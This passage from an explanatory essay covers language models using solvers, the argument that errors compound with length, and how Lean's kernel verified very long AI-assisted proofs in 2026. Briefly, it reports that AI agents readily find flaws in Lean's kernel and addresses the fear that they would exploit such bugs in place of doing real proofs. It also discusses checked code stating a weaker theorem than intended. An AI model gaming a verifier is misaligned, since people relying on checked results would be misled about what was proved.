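| Shift scheduling | 70.8 | 42.5 |
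| Vehicle routes | 41.7 | 0.0 |
| Packing items into bins | 26.7 | 14.2 |
| Project planning | 8.3 | 2.5 |
| Assigning crews | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Feasible answers were usually good, averaging 89% to 96% of the best possible value depending on the model. Tso and colleagues conclude that satisfying the constraints is the main difficulty. But for problems involving facilities and vehicle routes, the typical feasible answer was almost 10% worse than the best, and no model found an optimal one.

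Some of the failures may be misunderstandings rather than failures to search. In project planning, every model's most common error was a task that was "too short". A task that runs from period 1 to period 3 lasts three periods if you count both ends, but two if you subtract. In bin packing, models often named bins that didn't exist, such as "b2-1", which could mean the first copy of bin b2. A solver would not prevent either mistake if the model wrote it into the program.

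The benchmark itself may contain a translation error. Its sample facility problem requires exactly one centre to serve each customer, but the printed solver formulation allows several centres to share a customer. When capacity is tight, sharing can be cheaper than any answer the prompt permits. That could explain part of the 0% for facilities.

### Does the solver or the model do the reasoning?

These systems can be described as a solver that reasons and a model that only translates. Results on the largest puzzles, 12×12 grids with about 10¹⁰⁴ possible tables each, support this description. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none of these grids alone and all of them with the ASP solver, which did the searching that the model could not do in text. The model wrote roughly 25,000 tokens in both cases.

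The other description is that the model reasons by deciding what the variables are, choosing how to represent them and writing the right program. This fits the differences between models, whose scores on the new grids ranged from 37.0% to 97.7% with the same solver. In *The Bicameral Model* (2026), a small language model with access to Z3 made no successful queries on 1,000 logic puzzles and scored lower than it did without the solver. Skill at solving puzzles directly doesn't fully carry over to using a solver. Averaged over all of Ishay and Lee's tests, o4-mini beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by 20 points without the solver but scored almost five points lower than it with the solver.

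The second description explains more of the remaining errors, since 249 of the 258 failures after revision came from the programs that the models wrote and only 9 from the solver running out of time. But the first explains why the method suits an autoregressive model so well. The model still writes the program from left to right, and one wrong line can ruin it, but each line usually has to match only one sentence of the request. When the model writes the itinerary itself, its choice of hotel has to fit flights that it hasn't written yet.

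## Machine-checked proofs: do errors accumulate with length?

A program for a travel solver is short, and most of its lines depend on only one sentence of the request. A long proof is harder to get right, because one wrong step anywhere can invalidate the whole. Yann LeCun has argued that autoregressive models are bound to fail at such outputs as they grow longer. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and nothing later can repair the damage. An output of n steps is then entirely right with probability

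(1 − e)ⁿ

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) identifies a 2022 paper by LeCun as the most-cited statement of the argument that errors compound exponentially with length. If a model has an independent 1% chance of getting each of the 81 cells of a Sudoku grid wrong, it completes 0.99⁸¹, or about 44%, of grids correctly. The chance of making no errors halves roughly every (ln 2)/e steps, where e is the error rate per step. This is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%.

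In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof, written with the AI model Claude, is 17 million lines long. By LeCun's formula, a model would need an error rate of (ln 2)/17,000,000, or about four in a hundred million per line, to have an even chance of getting every line right. The algebra is correct, so either the model was that accurate or the formula does not describe how it worked.

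### Constant, independent and irrecoverable errors

In practice, the error rate varies from step to step. On the star graphs with two arms, GPT-2 Large did as well on 20-node paths as on five-node ones, because almost all the risk lay in the first step. Miranda cites a 2023 study which found that performance collapses as more results have to build on one another, not as the number of tokens grows. So n should count hard decisions rather than tokens. This lowers the predicted risk of error for outputs that are mostly routine, but a proof can contain thousands of hard decisions.

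Errors aren't independent either. Suppose a model never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it gets about 60% of 81-step outputs right instead of the 44% the formula predicts. At 1,000 steps it still gets about half of them right, while the formula predicts 0.004%. Clustered errors spoil fewer outputs because many of them fall in outputs that already contain an error. On the harder half of the tasks, though, longer outputs are still more likely to fail.

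The assumption that errors are irrecoverable matters most. When LeCun repeated the argument in a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman asked whether a model might correct itself. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, tested this by giving a small Llama 3 model the false opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple". Sometimes the model retracted the claim in its next sentence, and sometimes it continued as if the claim were true. This shows that a model can recover from an error, but one prompt isn't enough to tell how often models do.

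Miranda proposes replacing the formula with a chain that has two states, on track and off track. If the model leaves the track with probability e at each step and returns with probability r, the long-run share of steps on track is r/(r + e). With e at 1% and r at 20%, that share is 95%, however long the text becomes. This describes written reasoning reasonably well, because an abandoned attempt there does no harm. But a wrong step makes a finished proof invalid even if later text acknowledges the mistake, so something has to find and remove the error.

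Miranda hypothesizes that the models simply make fewer errors, because the leading laboratories have used data and computation to reduce e until 1/e exceeds the length of most tasks. In 2022 a person had to supervise nearly every step, whereas by 2026 long runs by AI agents were routine. But those years also brought reasoning models and better tools, which help models recover from errors.

### What next-token training amplifies

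In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) give a more rigorous result about length that doesn't rely on LeCun's three assumptions. They studied misspecification, which means that no setting of the model's weights reproduces the true distribution. Under the assumptions of Lin and colleagues' proof, any compact model is misspecified for their distribution of logic formulas and solutions.

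The researchers compare distributions over whole sequences using the squared Hellinger distance:

D² = sum over all sequences of (√p − √q)²

Here p and q are the probabilities that the two distributions give to a sequence. D² is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no sequence in common. The trained model can end up several times further from the true distribution than the best model that the network could represent, and the question is how this amplification factor grows with the length H.

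Without misspecification, the trained model's error shrinks with more data at a rate that does not depend on the text's length H, provided the set of possible models doesn't expand with length. This follows from an earlier theorem that Rohatgi and colleagues build on. With misspecification, ordinary next-token training can produce a model at a distance of around ε²H when one at ε² was available. If ε² is 0.001 and the text has 500 tokens, the distance can reach roughly 0.5, which is enough to spoil a large share of the outputs.

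This is partly because the usual training loss takes the logarithm of each probability. If a model is nearly perfect but gives a few rare texts far too little probability at every token, the penalty grows with the length of those texts. A model that is slightly wrong everywhere can then get a better score.

Changing the loss doesn't fully solve the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for any method that fits the model one position at a time, there are cases where the factor grows at least in proportion to H, even with unlimited data. However, their construction gives each position its own weights, whereas a transformer uses the same weights at every position. The best model's distance in that construction is also only 2⁻ᴴ, or about 10⁻³⁰ at 100 tokens, so multiplying it by 100 still leaves an error too small to detect. The practical worry comes from the ε²H example for ordinary training.

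A method that compares whole sequences can keep the factor constant, but it takes too much computation to be practical. The researchers also prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no fast algorithm can keep the factor constant for one simple family of autoregressive models.

This supports the critics' complaint that training one token at a time can harm the output as a whole. It differs from LeCun's claim that every long output must fail. The claim here is that training may miss a better model of the same kind, and it applies to text sampled directly from the model without any checking.

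### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. An author, human or AI, usually writes short commands that tell Lean how to build each part of the argument. Lean expands these into a fully detailed proof and passes it to the kernel. The kernel is a small trusted program that has to check every proof before Lean accepts it (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

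Suppose Lean has already accepted the theorem that if a whole number n is even, n² is even. To prove that 6² is even, the author applies this theorem to the number 6 and a proof that 6 is even. Lean's kernel puts 6 in place of n, confirms that the supplied proof proves exactly "6 is even", and accepts the conclusion "6² is even". If the author had supplied a proof that 8 is even, the kernel would have rejected the step, even though 6² is even. A proof of any length breaks down into small checks like this one. Later proofs can use an accepted theorem without repeating its proof.

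The argument then depends on the kernel having no errors. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, acknowledges that AI agents are very effective at finding flaws in the kernel, and refers to two August 2026 reports of such flaws. Lean now comes with four more kernels, so that a bug in one is unlikely to be in all of them. One of them, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that it can't accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both con-leche and that proof under Breitner's supervision. Breitner has not seen an AI agent exploit a kernel bug instead of doing the mathematics, as some people had feared, unless someone asked it to.

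### The long proofs of 2026

Three results from autumn 2026 are among the longest outputs that a language model has helped write and a program has fully checked.

| Theorem | Released | Lines of Lean | Mathematics to start from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | September | 13 million | A published proof |
| Classification of finite simple groups | October | 43.1 million | More than 500 published articles |
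| Riemann hypothesis | November | 17 million | No earlier proof |

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude translated a proof into Lean in 11 days, working largely on its own. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), Claude followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument, so mathematicians had already supplied the overall plan.

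Claude's first attempts failed, partly because of length. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The solution was a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, describes it as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and the others could look up which pieces were ready to work on. Each piece had its own file, which Lean could check separately. A researcher directed dozens of agents working in parallel. By Anthropic's count, the finished version has 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas.

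Martin reports that in a later experiment, 1,000 agents proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer them. One agent led the other 999, and they shared their progress through a database. Their proof was one-seventh as long as the first. But they started with 59 intermediate statements to prove, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the first run, so the hardest decisions about how to prove the theorem had already been made.

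Human proofs accumulate errors with length too. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and about 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to translate it into a formal proof. The work exposed many small mistakes in the published articles and 34 more noteworthy problems, which decades of expert reading had not removed. The published argument for one major step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, had a flaw, and the formal proof had to take a different route.

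The Riemann proof was new mathematics. Alpöge wrote it with Claude, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, and Breitner calls it AI-written. One day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, and dozens of people had compiled the code by then. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the checks on the proof's 175,187 files, which rest on only three standard axioms. Con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in three and a quarter minutes, using 64 processor threads.

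The number of lines is a poor measure of how much can go wrong. Claude's two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem reach the same result, but LeCun's formula allows seven times the error rate for the shorter one. Length is also no great achievement if the work is repetitive. A Mathstodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026) describes a Lean library of 240 million lines, longer than the three proofs in the table combined, which confirms the Riemann hypothesis only up to a height of 10⁸.

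### Retrying one piece at a time

None of this required an error rate of four in a hundred million. Suppose an attempt at a step succeeds half the time, retries are independent, and the checker never accepts a wrong step. The chance that 40 attempts all fail is

(1/2)⁴⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹³

which is below one in a trillion. The average step takes two attempts. If all 17 million lines were steps of this kind, the chance of getting stuck anywhere would be about 1 in 65,000. An even chance of finishing would take only 25 attempts per line at most.

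When the checker runs also matters. The first Fermat proof has about 440 lines per theorem. Suppose the agents got each line wrong 0.1% of the time and could fix a theorem only by rewriting it. They would write a typical theorem correctly 64% of the time, so if each theorem were checked separately, they would need about 1.6 attempts on average. If the checker ran only on the complete proof, all 13 million lines would have to be right at once, and the chance of that would be roughly 1 in 10⁵⁶⁴⁹.

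The agents wrote much more than they kept. Martin estimates that the first Fermat run produced roughly 6 billion tokens, or about 460 for every line of the finished proof. A line of code takes far fewer tokens than that, so most of the text went into reasoning, coordination and failed attempts. Under LeCun's assumptions, a 50% chance of writing 6 billion tokens without an error would require a per-token error rate of about one in nine billion.

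Real retries aren't independent, though. If one theorem in 1,000 is too hard for the model, about 30 of the 29,511 stay unproved however often the agents try. The agents then have to undo an earlier choice, for instance by splitting a larger theorem differently. The kernel gives little help with this. It accepts any true lemma, even one that doesn't help prove the larger theorem, and the agents can't tell from a rejected proof whether the statement is false or they just haven't found the argument. No attempt to translate the faulty argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem could have succeeded. People may be most useful at such points, but the published accounts don't report how often they intervened.

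### What the kernel cannot check

A checker verifies the theorem as stated, which may not be the theorem its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A true statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous because its proof passes every check. Leaving the hotel's minimum stay out of Dana's travel program creates the same problem.

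Such mismatches occur in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to the Xena post, the code for about 38 of these doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume so.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as proofs that may be designed to mislead, and recommends comparing the proved theorem with a separately written statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities made this comparison for the Riemann hypothesis with two independent tools. That statement fits on one line and was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, where experts had examined it. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends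 on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's agents had proved it, since a wrong list of groups would probably have made the theorem false.

Most tasks have no equivalent of the kernel. Programs can check a Sudoku grid or a timetable against written rules, but no program can certify that a legal brief is sound or that a history book never contradicts itself. A person or another model has to judge those, and either can make mistakes. Suppose half of all attempts at a step are wrong, and the judge accepts every correct attempt and one in 1,000 wrong ones. About 0.1% of the accepted steps are then wrong, and LeCun's formula applies again with e = 0.001. A 100-step output is right about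 90% of the time, a 1,000-step output about 37% of the time, and a 10,000-step output almost never.
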